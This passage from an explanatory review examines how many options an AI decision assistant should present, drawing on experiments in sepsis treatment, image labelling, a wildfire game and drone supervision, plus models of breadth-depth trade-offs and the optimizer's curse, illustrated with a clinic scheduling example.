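Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid, and 47.1% without advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The most direct test of list length compared one recommendation with two or three options to consider. The gap was 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that one option is better than several.

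The study gives some reason to doubt that offering several treatments is better than recommending one. The options always included the recommended treatment, so physicians who received them saw everything that physicians given only the recommendation saw, plus one or two more treatments. They did about as well as physicians with no advice.

The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI was weak. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. In the experiment, a physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. The physicians did far better, largely by altering the advice, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. When the recommendation was poor,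 38.8% of their choices were one step away from it, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases. Treatments one step away were optimal much more often than those further away.

Physicians with several options were less selective. When the listed treatments were poor, they picked one 17.8% of the time, while unaided physicians chose those treatments only 1.8% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, and some of the differences could be due to chance, so it is a possible explanation rather than a finding. If it is right, it weakens the argument that offering alternatives keeps people from accepting the machine's first answer. Physicians with a single answer took it unchanged in only about 27% of decisions. However, more than 90% of the participants had over five years' experience in intensive care, and novices might be less likely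 to change the advice.

The three groups did not differ in how usable they rated the display. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, they would have missed the difference in decision quality.

The physicians' later comments are weaker evidence. Of the 158 who commented, six described confusion or discomfort when the AI offered conflicting alternatives, and five of those six were in the group shown options to consider. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. But seven people in that group called such options potentially useful. In the options-to-avoid group, 23 physicians wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do, so they were objecting to the kind of advice, not its length.

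A single recommendation may have a delayed drawback that separate cases can't reveal. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which an AI told players exactly which move to make. Their immediate decisions improved, but once the guidance stopped, they made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. Signals that only told players to pay attention helped less at the time but led to stronger play afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. A manager who takes a finished plan from the assistant may likewise be less prepared for the questions it raises.

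### Ward's case against aiming for more

Ward published his review in the same month as the ChatGPT studies and reached nearly the opposite view. He objects to offering people more options regardless of context. On his reading of the research, extra information and choice make people more confident and certain, but also make decisions harder and less satisfying and lead to poorer outcomes.

If that is right, designers can't rely on complaints to detect overload, because people who feel surer of a worse decision have no reason to object to the list. But Misuraca and colleagues count lower confidence among the signs of overload. The near-zero average effect in the 2010 meta-analysis also doesn't support a general claim that more choice leads to poorer outcomes.

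Ward's argument is stronger where he attaches conditions to it. He finds that familiarity with the options reduces the harm, that effortful, difficult or complex decisions increase it, and that the variety within the set also matters. Anyone who aims always to offer more options ignores these conditions. The later sepsis experiment fits his account, since experts facing complex cases got no visible benefit from one or two extra treatments. The ChatGPT studies don't refute it, because the participants had almost nothing to decide.

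His view leaves room for AI to help people choose instead of listing options for them. But a designer can't assume that a second model will handle any number of options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models also choose less accurately as the list grows.

### Options for people who have too few

An assistant can most clearly help when a person can't think of enough options. In *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) studied 56 younger adults (average age 21) and 74 older adults (average age 74). Everyone chose one song for a road trip and another for a spacecraft journey. They first had five minutes to list all the suitable songs they could remember, and chose one from their own list. Then GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed five songs that matched their stated tastes, with links to the videos,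 and they chose again.

Both age groups found it much easier to choose from the AI's five songs. The benefit was greater when choosing for the spacecraft, where people had no experience to draw on. Satisfaction with the chosen song did not change. Without AI, older people who scored lower on cognitive tests found the road-trip choice harder, but this link disappeared when they used AI.

The AI round always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The experiment also compared five AI-made options with whatever people could recall, not with fifty options. Short lists may have been part of the trouble, because without AI, older people who remembered more songs tended to be more satisfied and to find choosing easier. But the correlations were weak, and a good memory might explain both the longer lists and the better experience of choosing. A clinic manager with no ideas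 of her own is in a similar position to people who recalled few songs, and the first few plans from an assistant may make her choice easier, even if later ones do not.

The benefit of extra ideas may also depend on when they arrive. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of a team that gathers ideas, keeps the best *k* of them and then develops those. Each idea has a quality drawn at random from the same distribution, whether a person or an AI produced it. If the AI contributes early, the team picks its *k* ideas from a larger pool, and their average quality rises. Ideas that arrive after this selection come already written out, and under the model's main assumption the team keeps some of them without comparing them with the others. Such late ideas are only of average quality. If *M* is the expected average of the *k* selected ideas, *μ* is the average of all ideas, and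 the team keeps *r* late ones, the average quality of everything it keeps is

(*kM* + *rμ*) / (*k* + *r*)

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best 3 of 12 ideas then average about 85. If the AI adds 12 more ideas before the selection, the best 3 of 24 average 92. If it instead adds three ideas after the selection and the team accepts them all, the average of the six drops to about 67. This is a theoretical result, not an experimental one, and a team that compared the late ideas with its earlier ones would avoid most of the loss. Still, the situation could arise at the clinic if the manager has narrowed 12 plans to 3 and the assistant sends three more in finished prose while she is working out the details.

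### When the number of options misleads

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) paired each of its product recommendations, which included instant coffees, with an AI-written explanation. The researchers began with six items and changed the number after people in a pilot study reported feeling overwhelmed. Those reports don't come from a controlled comparison, but they fit the ChatGPT results if the amount of text matters as well as the number of items. The clinic's 12 plans, with three scenarios each, are closer to the six explained products than to the 60 song titles, which are quick to scan.

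A long list of options can also give a person little real choice if the options differ only in wording, and she still has to read them to find that out. *HiLDe* (2025) describes programmers trying two coding assistants that offered alternative pieces of code. Several found the simpler assistant's alternatives too similar to be much use. One said that the logic was the same and only the format differed, and another picked the first alternative almost every time. Participants also often accepted insecure code when safer alternatives were available, because they lacked the context to tell them apart.

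### The results side by side

The table covers the experiments that compared different sets of options or kinds of help. None reports how long people took with each number of options, although time is the most obvious thing a long list uses up.

| Study and domain | Options compared | Objective quality | Satisfaction or ease | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: popular songs from ChatGPT | 3 to 30, and 3 to 60 | Not measured | Slightly higher with longer lists | Not reported |
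| Kim and colleagues: places to visit, from ChatGPT or a friend | 3, 20 or 70 | Not measured | Intention to visit highest at 70 for ChatGPT and at 20 for the friend | Not reported |
| Kim and colleagues: places to visit, from ChatGPT or a travel agency | 10 or 60 | Not measured | No change for ChatGPT, lower at 60 for the agency | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues: drone designs, figures only | 2, 8 or 16, each with a different problem | Best design chosen by 97%, 48% and 41% | Not measured | Most finished the whole study within 40 minutes |
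| Sivaraman and colleagues: sepsis treatment | No advice, 1 recommended, 2–3 to consider, or 1–3 to avoid | Optimal choice in 47%, 56%, 48% and 43% of decisions | No difference in usability ratings among the three displays | Median of 106 seconds a case overall |
| Ishibashi and colleagues: songs for a journey | The person's own recalled list, or 5 from AI | Not measured | Same satisfaction, easier choice with AI | Five-minute limits, actual times not reported |

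## Setting the number of options

A designer can estimate a sensible list length for the clinic from how much time the manager has to choose and how well she can judge a plan in that time. The designer can't copy a length from any of these experiments.

### Many plans briefly or a few in depth

With 24 minutes, the manager can spend two minutes on each of 12 plans or eight minutes on each of three. The 12 are more likely to include an excellent plan, but she is less likely to recognise it. Researchers call this the *breadth-depth problem*.

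*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out how a chooser should divide a fixed number of tests among options. Each option has a hidden probability of success, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each test shows one success or failure. The chooser must assign all the tests before seeing any results, then takes the option that looks best.

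Suppose the chooser can run 100 tests. Under their formula, testing two options 50 times each gives the pick an average success probability of 0.66, because the better of two random options is seldom outstanding. Testing 100 options once each gives 0.67, because about half of them pass and nothing separates those that do. Testing ten options ten times each gives 0.87. This is the best even split, and it leaves 90 options untested. When the number of tests is large, the best number of options is roughly its square root. With five tests or fewer, it is best to use each test on a different option.

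The rule changes somewhat with the quality of the options. When good options are rare, it is better to look at more options, and the best number grows with the budget to the power of 0.64 instead of about 0.5. So an assistant whose plans are nearly all serviceable can show a shorter list than one that produces mostly poor plans and an occasional excellent one.

Reading time is easier to divide than tests are. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021) let the chooser split a fixed amount of time as finely as she likes. They assume that the options look alike beforehand, that she divides her time before learning anything about them, and that she can't pick an option she hasn't examined. Her judgement of each option is noisy, but it becomes more accurate as she spends longer on it. Her capacity is the available time multiplied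 by the variance of the options' true values and divided by the variance of the noise, so it depends on the task as well as the person. The same manager has more capacity when the plans differ greatly in value than when they are about equally good.

At small capacity, the best number of options is exactly five, however the true values are distributed. When noise dominates, the benefit of examining *n* options is proportional to *m*(*n*)/√*n*, where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numerator grows because more draws give a higher maximum on average, and the denominator grows because each option gets a smaller share of the time. The ratio is 0.515 for four options, 0.520 for five and 0.517 for six, so a designer could offer four or six with little loss.

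When capacity is large, the best number of options to examine, *n*, grows more slowly than capacity. If the true values follow a normal distribution, *n* multiplied by its natural logarithm roughly equals capacity. If they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, *n* grows roughly with the cube root of capacity, because no option can be far better than the rest and a wide search has less to gain. In the cases that Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote tried, splitting time equally among the examined options was always best.

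Real plans also lead to further choices. If the manager picks reminders, she must then choose which patients get them and how many days ahead. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, extended the problem to such trees of decisions and found that it is usually best to examine only two branches at each step and look many steps ahead. Examining more branches was better only when capacity was low and good outcomes were rare, and often by a small margin.

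A manager can also change her mind halfway through, which these models mostly don't allow. When Moreno-Bote and colleagues allowed testing in waves, the best strategy started with more options and narrowed them down as results came in. The fixed square-root rule still performed within 9% of that strategy.

### A simple model of noisy judgement

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plans' true values vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The manager divides her time equally among *n* plans, so the error in her estimate of each has a variance of *cn*, where *c* is the error variance if she spent all her time on one plan.

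Her estimates then have a variance of 1 + *cn*, and the highest of them averages *m*(*n*)√(1 + *cn*). But the plans themselves account for only 1/(1 + *cn*) of that variance, and the rest is error. On average, a plan's true value is that same fraction of its estimate. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of her pick:

*m*(*n*) / √(1 + *cn*)

This is the formula that Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote derive for normally distributed values, with *c* equal to 1 divided by capacity.

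| Plans on the list | *m*(*n*) | Value of her pick if *c* = 0.2 | Value of her pick if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The turning point is 10 plans when *c* is 0.2 and 6 when *c* is 1, and it stays at 5 once *c* exceeds about 3. For smaller values of *c*, the turning point rises to 19 plans at 0.05 and about 50 at 0.01. Someone with a hundred times the capacity (a *c* of 0.01 instead of 1) should therefore look at only about eight times as many plans.

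The curve is flat near its peak. When *c* is 0.2, a list of 5 and a list of 20 both give more than 90% of the best result, while a list of 2 gives little more than half. An experiment that compared 5 options with 20 would find almost no difference, even though the peak is at 10. An inverted U can therefore produce average effects near zero. In this model, a designer who is unsure should worry more about showing two plans than about showing twelve. However, the model assumes that the manager can judge a plan even in a very short time, which matters when the plans are long.

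### Why the apparent best of many disappoints

A plan can get the highest estimate because it is good or because the manager has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if she always picks the highest estimate, her picks will on average turn out worse than she expected. This is true even if she is no more likely to overrate any given plan than to underrate it.

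Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if someone has unbiased estimates of several plans' values and picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the plan's true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. So the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best one. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best plan, so it must average at least zero for the chosen plan.

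The disappointment grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good, the highest of three estimates is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and the highest of ten by 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the plans differ in value, because the best plan is then more likely to get the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 for three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, replacing the 0.22 that the original paper had reported because of a faulty simulation.

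In the model above, suppose the clinic's plans save six minutes per patient on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes, and *c* is 0.2. With 5 plans, the one she rates highest looks as if it will save 10.9 minutes but really saves 8.5. With 10 plans, the figures are 14.0 and 8.7. With 20 plans, they are 18.5 and 8.5. Going from 5 plans to 20 adds more than seven minutes to the saving she expects but almost nothing to the saving her patients get. She may well be pleased with the longer list until the new timetable starts and the saving falls short.

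An assistant that shows an estimated saving beside each plan and sorts the plans by saving creates the same problem before she has read any of them. The problem is milder when the estimates share errors. If every estimate uses the same wrong figure for patient numbers, they may all be too high or too low together, and picking the highest adds less bias.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected before analysing the plan, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. In the ten-plan example, the winner's estimate of 14.0 minutes is 8 above the average of 6. Dividing those 8 minutes by 1 + *cn*, which is 3, leaves 2.7, so the true expected saving is 8.7 minutes. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the same plan still wins, but it may no longer be worth adopting. For example, the estimate of 14.0 would justify a disruption that requires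 a saving of ten minutes, but the adjusted estimate of 8.7 would not.

Ben-Haim objects that it is hard to know beforehand what to expect. He suggests an approach closer to Simon's satisficing, in which the chooser sets a minimum and prefers the option whose estimate can be off by the most, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. Suppose she needs to save at least ten minutes. One plan is estimated to save 14 minutes, with a typical error of 4, and another 12 minutes, with a typical error of 1. The first still meets her minimum if the estimate is too high by one typical error, and the second if it is too high by two, so she should take the second. An assistant can help by showing how uncertain each estimate is.

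### The freedom to ignore the rest

In the model, 20 plans are worse than 10 only because the manager spreads her attention over all 20. If she reads any 10 and ignores the rest, she is back at 0.89. Defenders of the long list are right that extra options can't hurt her if ignoring them takes no effort, she doesn't mind leaving them unread, and she knows roughly how many to read.

The first fails when the manager has to look at a plan to dismiss it. If dismissing surplus plans takes half her time, *c* doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the best she can do is 0.69, with eight plans. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote contrast their fixed budget with older models of consumer choice, in which people keep their lists short because each added option has a search or mental cost. Both can apply to the same person, since the manager has only 24 minutes and reading each heading takes some of them.

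A sense of duty to look at every option is harder to put into a formula. She will have to explain her choice to the nurses, and one of them may ask why she passed over the ninth plan. To avoid admitting that she never read it, she may skim all 12, although she'd choose better by reading five. A consultant's client or a doctor with an anxious patient could be in the same position.

Researchers have closely measured only one of the three, badly divided attention. Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022), in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, asked 126 people to choose among imaginary apricot suppliers. In each round, participants got 2 to 32 coins, each of which bought one sample apricot from one supplier. They spent all their coins before learning which apricots were good, then bought 100 apricots from a supplier they had sampled.

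With two or three coins, people tried nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With the largest budgets, they tried only about four suppliers for every ten coins and deliberately ignored the rest. The number of suppliers they tried grew with the budget to the power of about 3/4, which is higher than the 1/2 in the square-root rule for larger budgets. At the budgets tested, people's exponent averaged 0.80 in markets where most suppliers were bad, compared with an ideal of 0.88, and 0.69 where most were good, compared with an ideal of 0.61. They adjusted to the type of market in the right direction but not far enough. They also spread their coins too evenly among the suppliers they tried.

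These mistakes did little harm. In rounds that called for some depth, people got 8.7% fewer good apricots than an ideal chooser in the bad markets, and about 2.5% fewer elsewhere. But people who came from a bad market kept trying too many suppliers in the next one. A manager used to weak suggestions might likewise keep reading every plan after the assistant improves.

In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) ran a later version with 20 suppliers and let 40 participants decide how many coins to spend on each purchase. The number of suppliers participants tried no longer differed significantly from the ideal, though with 20 people in each type of market, the study could have missed a small difference. However, participants varied their spending between purchases more than was ideal.

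So people seem quite good at ignoring surplus options when nothing makes it difficult. But each supplier in these experiments was a blank segment of a wheel on a touch screen, which participants could skip without reading anything or being asked about it afterwards. The results support the free-to-ignore argument for options of that kind, but they don't show that a manager can skip seven well-written plans as easily. If long lists do harm her, the likelier causes are the work of screening the options and the duty to consider them.

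### A number for the clinic

To apply the model to the clinic, the designer has to account for reading time. The manager needs two minutes to read each plan before she can judge it. With *n* plans, reading takes 2*n* of her 24 minutes, which leaves 24/*n* − 2 minutes to weigh each one.

The designer also needs to know how reliable her judgement is. One way to find out is to have two managers who know the clinic score the same old plans separately, after two minutes of reading and four of weighing each. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores is the share of the variance that comes from the plans themselves. Suppose it is 0.5. The error variance after four minutes then equals the variance of the true values, which is 1 in the model. (If the managers share a blind spot, the correlation will make them look more reliable than they are.)

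Error variance is inversely proportional to weighing time, as in the earlier model, so with *n* plans it is 4 divided by 24/*n* − 2. Putting this in place of *cn* gives the expected value of her pick:

*m*(*n*) √((12 − *n*) / (12 + *n*))

| Plans on the list | Minutes to weigh each | Expected value of her pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.64 |
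| 10 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The best number of plans for the clinic is an estimated five, though four or six would do nearly as well. Under this model, if she is shown 12 plans, she finishes reading as her meeting starts and can do no better than choose at random. This overstates the harm, because she would learn something about a plan's merits while reading it, but it shows why long lists of long plans are riskier than the first model suggested. With the earlier standard deviation of three minutes per patient, showing ten plans instead of five would lose about 0.85 minutes per patient, or 85 minutes a day with a hundred patients.

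This five comes from the clinic's figures and changes with them, unlike the five that Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote found at small capacity. If the two managers' scores correlated at 0.2, the best number would be four, and at 0.8 it would be seven. With the original correlation of 0.5 but an hour instead of 24 minutes, it would be nine. So the designer needs to know how much time the manager has, which the assistant could ask her, but doesn't need a precise measure of reliability.

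The value of her pick also depends on how the assistant withholds the other seven plans. If it shows all 12 headings and she spends 15 seconds on each, she loses three minutes. Five is still the best number to read in full, but the value of her pick drops from 0.75 to 0.69 unless the headings help her choose which five.

The calculation so far treats the plans as random draws, but an assistant usually lists its highest-rated plans first. If its ranking is better than chance, the fifth plan will on average be weaker than the first, and she loses less by stopping early. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote likewise expect people with prior information about the options to consider fewer of them. Five is therefore closer to an upper limit for a well-sorted list.

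Even so, showing two options can work better than showing only the assistant's favourite. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied an algorithm that passes its top *k* items to a person who makes the final choice. Both rank the items with some error. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, they are more likely to find the best item with a list of two than if the algorithm chose alone or the person chose from all the items, because each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Donahue and colleagues proved this for one standard model of ranking errors and found the same pattern in simulations of another.

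The benefit depends on the person having her own view. When Donahue and colleagues assumed that the displayed order pulls the person's ranking towards the algorithm's, the pair did worse instead of better. That may be relevant to the sepsis experiment, in which physicians who saw two or three treatments did no better than those who saw one. The clinic manager knows things about her staff and patients that are not in the appointment records, so her errors should differ from the assistant's. But if she tends to choose whichever plan is listed first, four more plans will take up her time without giving her a real second opinion.

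## Cutting a long list to a short one

An assistant can write 12 plans, score them all and show the clinic manager only the best five or so, which saves her from reading the rest.

The gain depends on how well the scores predict what the plans would achieve. Suppose the assistant shows four of the 12, and the plans save six minutes per patient on average with a standard deviation of three, as before. If the scores are worthless, the four are a random sample that also averages six minutes, and the best of the 12 is missing two times in three. If the scores correlate at 0.5 with the true savings, and both follow normal distributions, the four average about 7.5 minutes, and the manager has a third as much to read.

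### Four ways to show a few plans

Suppose five plans meet the clinic's budget and staffing limits, and the assistant scores them out of 100. One text-message reminder per appointment gets 82, two reminders 80, a nurse at the door 77, an evening session 62 and new booking software 42. The assistant could present them in four ways:

- A single recommendation shows only the top plan, one reminder.
- A ranked list of three shows one reminder, two reminders and the nurse, in that order, with the others a click away.
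- A diverse shortlist of three shows the best plan of each kind: one reminder, the nurse and the evening session. Two reminders scored 80, but they are too similar to one reminder to deserve a place.
- An enforced action set shows the plans that pass some rule, and the manager can't choose any other.

A single recommendation is the quickest to read, and in the sepsis experiment physicians who got one did at least as well as those who got several. But it gives the manager nothing to compare it with. A ranked list gives her alternatives, although variations on one idea can fill the top places. A diverse shortlist avoids this by replacing a similar plan that scored 80 with a different one that scored 62. This makes the list worse if the scores are right, but better if they leave out something she knows, such as which of her nurses would like evening work.

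Apple's *Multiple options*, a page of advice for app designers, recommends both ranking options and varying them. Its example is a map app that offers one route without tolls, one scenic route and one that uses highways. The page also advises designers to avoid offering too many options, fit them on one screen, put the most likely first and describe similar options so that their differences are clear. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) repeats this advice in its review of industry guidelines. Most of the advice is sensible, but Apple gives no maximum number of options and no experimental results to support it.

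Apple suggests that an app could select the first option by default, so that people can act without reading the rest. This suits music better than timetables. If the clinic's assistant did it, a hurried manager would in effect have a single recommendation with four plans underneath it.

### Holding people to the list

The case for making people choose only from a short list comes from experiments on labelling images. In these experiments, people choose from a *prediction set*, the answers that a program rates as plausible. Such a restriction seems hard to justify, since people who can also choose other answers have every option on the list and more.

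Researchers usually build these sets with *conformal prediction*. They take a sample of past cases with known answers and note the score the program gave the right answer in each. Then they find the cutoff that would have kept the right answer in, say, 95% of those cases. For a new case, the program shows every answer that scores above the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. It might hold one answer for a clear photograph and six for a blurred one.

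*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed making experts choose from such sets. Sets of varying length consistently did better than lists of a fixed length, but the experts were simulated. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then ran the experiment with 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories and gave 194,407 answers. Some could choose only from the prediction set, while others also had an "Other" button that let them pick any category.

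On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the program 84.8%. People confined to the set did better than people with the "Other" button at every cutoff that performed well enough to be worth using. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people with the button sometimes found the right answer when it was missing from the set, but there were more cases in which the set contained the right answer and they still got it wrong. Confinement wouldn't have prevented all of those mistakes, since people can also pick a wrong answer from inside the set.

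When the set included the right answer, people were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the images were very easy. Choice overload may explain this, but a smaller set also makes a lucky guess more likely, as with the drone designs. Removing wrong answers therefore helps even a person who feels no strain.

Letting a list's length vary may help even if people don't have to choose from it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared giving people no help, the program's top three answers, or a conformal set, which varies in length and was about as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. People recognised objects in photographs, named the emotion in online comments and classified names in sentences, and could ignore the suggestions. In all three tasks, they were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top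 three, though not always faster than with no help.

The researchers think people used the length of the set as a sign of how sure the program was. But the conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers instead of 3, so people may simply have had fewer wrong answers to reject. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a more limited benefit. On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with a single answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the program had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

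At the clinic, the assistant could likewise show one plan when it is far ahead of the rest and five when they are close.

### The action-set method

An image has one right label, and labelling it doesn't change the next image. In the decision loop, each choice changes what the person must decide next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, adapted enforced lists to decisions of this kind. Their method needs an AI agent that can score every available action. At each step:

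1. The agent gives each action a score, *q*.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The rescaled score is (*q* − lowest *q*) / (highest *q* − lowest *q*).
3. The system draws a small random boost, *W*, and adds it to every rescaled score except the best one.
4. It keeps the best action, along with every action whose boosted score is at least 1 − ε.
5. The person chooses one of the actions it has kept.

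The number ε lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much freedom the person has. Every action stays when ε is 1, and usually only the best one does when it is 0. The boost is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Straitouri and colleagues set σ to 0.01, which makes the average boost 0.008.

Applied to the clinic's five plans, with two values of ε, the method gives these results:

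| Plan | Score | Rescaled score | Kept when ε = 0.10? | Kept when ε = 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reminder | 82 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two reminders | 80 | 0.950 | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse at the door | 77 | 0.875 | About 1 time in 80 | Yes |
| Evening session | 62 | 0.500 | No | No |
| New booking software | 42 | 0.000 | No | No |

When ε is 0.10, a plan needs 0.90 to stay. The nurse plan falls short by 0.025, so it stays only if the random boost is at least that large. When ε is 0.20, it stays without a boost.

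With rescaling, adding a plan nobody would choose can change the shortlist. If the assistant adds a sixth plan with a score of 2, the range of scores doubles and the nurse's rescaled score rises to 0.94, which passes even when ε is 0.10. Rescaling can also remove a good plan. If five plans scored between 80 and 82, the lowest would still get 0, and the system would remove it over a difference of two points. A designer could avoid both problems by setting the cutoff in real units, for example by keeping every plan within one minute of the best.

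To choose ε, Straitouri and colleagues use a *bandit algorithm*, a procedure that tries several settings and concentrates further trials on the ones that do better. Their algorithm first divides the range from 0 to 1 into halves and has people make decisions with ε set to each midpoint, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any interval whose average result is too far below the best, splits the remaining intervals in half and repeats, with more trials per interval each time. It stops after a fixed total number of trials.

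This search works only if similar values of ε give similar results, so the method needs the random boost. Without the boost, the nurse would be off the list at ε = 0.124 and on it at ε = 0.125. The boost makes the probability that the nurse appears rise gradually with ε. Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the probabilities of the different action sets can change with ε. The limit depends on σ but not on the number of actions.

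ε ranges from almost no freedom to complete freedom, so the best value, if the search finds it, should do at least as well on average as either the AI or the person alone. Finding it takes a lot of data. In one illustrated run, the algorithm had a budget of 30,000 trials, with results taken from recorded games. The manager might choose a new plan once a month, so the designer would have to pool decisions from many clinics or set ε by judgement.

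### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game set in a burning forest. The forest was a square of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and then the fire spread at random to some of the healthy tiles next to those still burning. A burning tile left alone burned out after three steps. When nothing was burning, the player scored a point for each healthy tile left.

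The AI agent, a neural network trained to play the game, scored every burning tile. The system faded the tiles outside the action set so that players couldn't select them. The value of ε varied between rounds, and players did best when it was between about 0.08 and 0.12.

At the best setting, people using the system did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. This performance measure is close to the number of tiles lost, so people with the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people without it. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

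Most of that improvement came from the AI. The percentages imply that for every 100 tiles unaided people lose, people with the system lose about 70 and the AI alone loses about 72. The AI alone would therefore save about 28 of the 30 tiles. The remaining two are still interesting, because a person who is much worse than a machine at a task might be expected to worsen its results.

The experiment shows that a good filter helps people, but it can't establish that long lists had been overloading them. The system removed the tiles that the AI scored lowest, so the lists became better as they became shorter, and even a player who clicked at random would have improved. A test of overload would have to change the length of the list without changing the quality of the tiles on it.

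The game is also simplified, as the researchers acknowledge. The AI and the players had the same view of the forest, whereas the clinic manager has information that her assistant lacks. This could make her contribution larger than 2%, or make it more harmful to confine her to the assistant's list. The system also used the same ε in every situation, and it needs a list of separate actions, so it couldn't directly help her decide how many minutes to allow for each appointment.

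### The price of having no choice

The wildfire researchers reported how well people played, but an enforced list may also change how people feel about their work. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 people who supervised simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, people could select all six, four, two or only one, and the rest were greyed out.

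People with one selectable action saved the most drones and decided fastest. They also reported a lower workload than people with four or six. This is hardly surprising, because in the first nine videos the action that saved the drone was always selectable. Someone with one option only had to click it. (In the tenth video, no action could save the drone.)

The same people felt less autonomous than those in any other group, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Both gaps widened over the ten videos, even though people worked with the system for only about ten minutes. Motivation didn't differ among the groups, though Faas and colleagues think it might over a longer period.

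Differences among two, four and six actions were much smaller. Averaged over the nine videos, neither accuracy nor decision time differed significantly among these three groups. In a more detailed analysis, people with six actions started about 15 percentage points behind people with two, but had almost caught up by the ninth video. That fits the earlier evidence that familiarity protects people from overload.

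Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each additional point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because people learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel in control.

Two options were enough to restore most of the sense of autonomy. This is the most useful result for designers, because it means a shortlist can be very short without making people feel they are only approving the AI's decision. But it would also make it easy to give people the feeling of choice without a real choice. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", alternatives that make no practical difference.

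### Near-duplicates

The five scored plans show how a pseudo-choice can arise by accident. When ε is 0.10, the manager nearly always gets the one-reminder plan and the two-reminder plan. Both commit the clinic to text messages. If she doubts that her older patients read them, the shortlist is no use to her, even though both plans have excellent scores.

Any rule that judges plans one at a time can fill the short list with similar plans, because similar plans tend to get similar scores. The assistant could instead group the plans by what they would change at the clinic and show the best from each group. Whoever chooses reminders can then decide how many messages to send. But somebody must decide which differences matter when grouping the plans. The software might group a nurse at the door with a nurse on the telephone, even though the nurses might consider them quite different ideas.

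### Cutting the right answer

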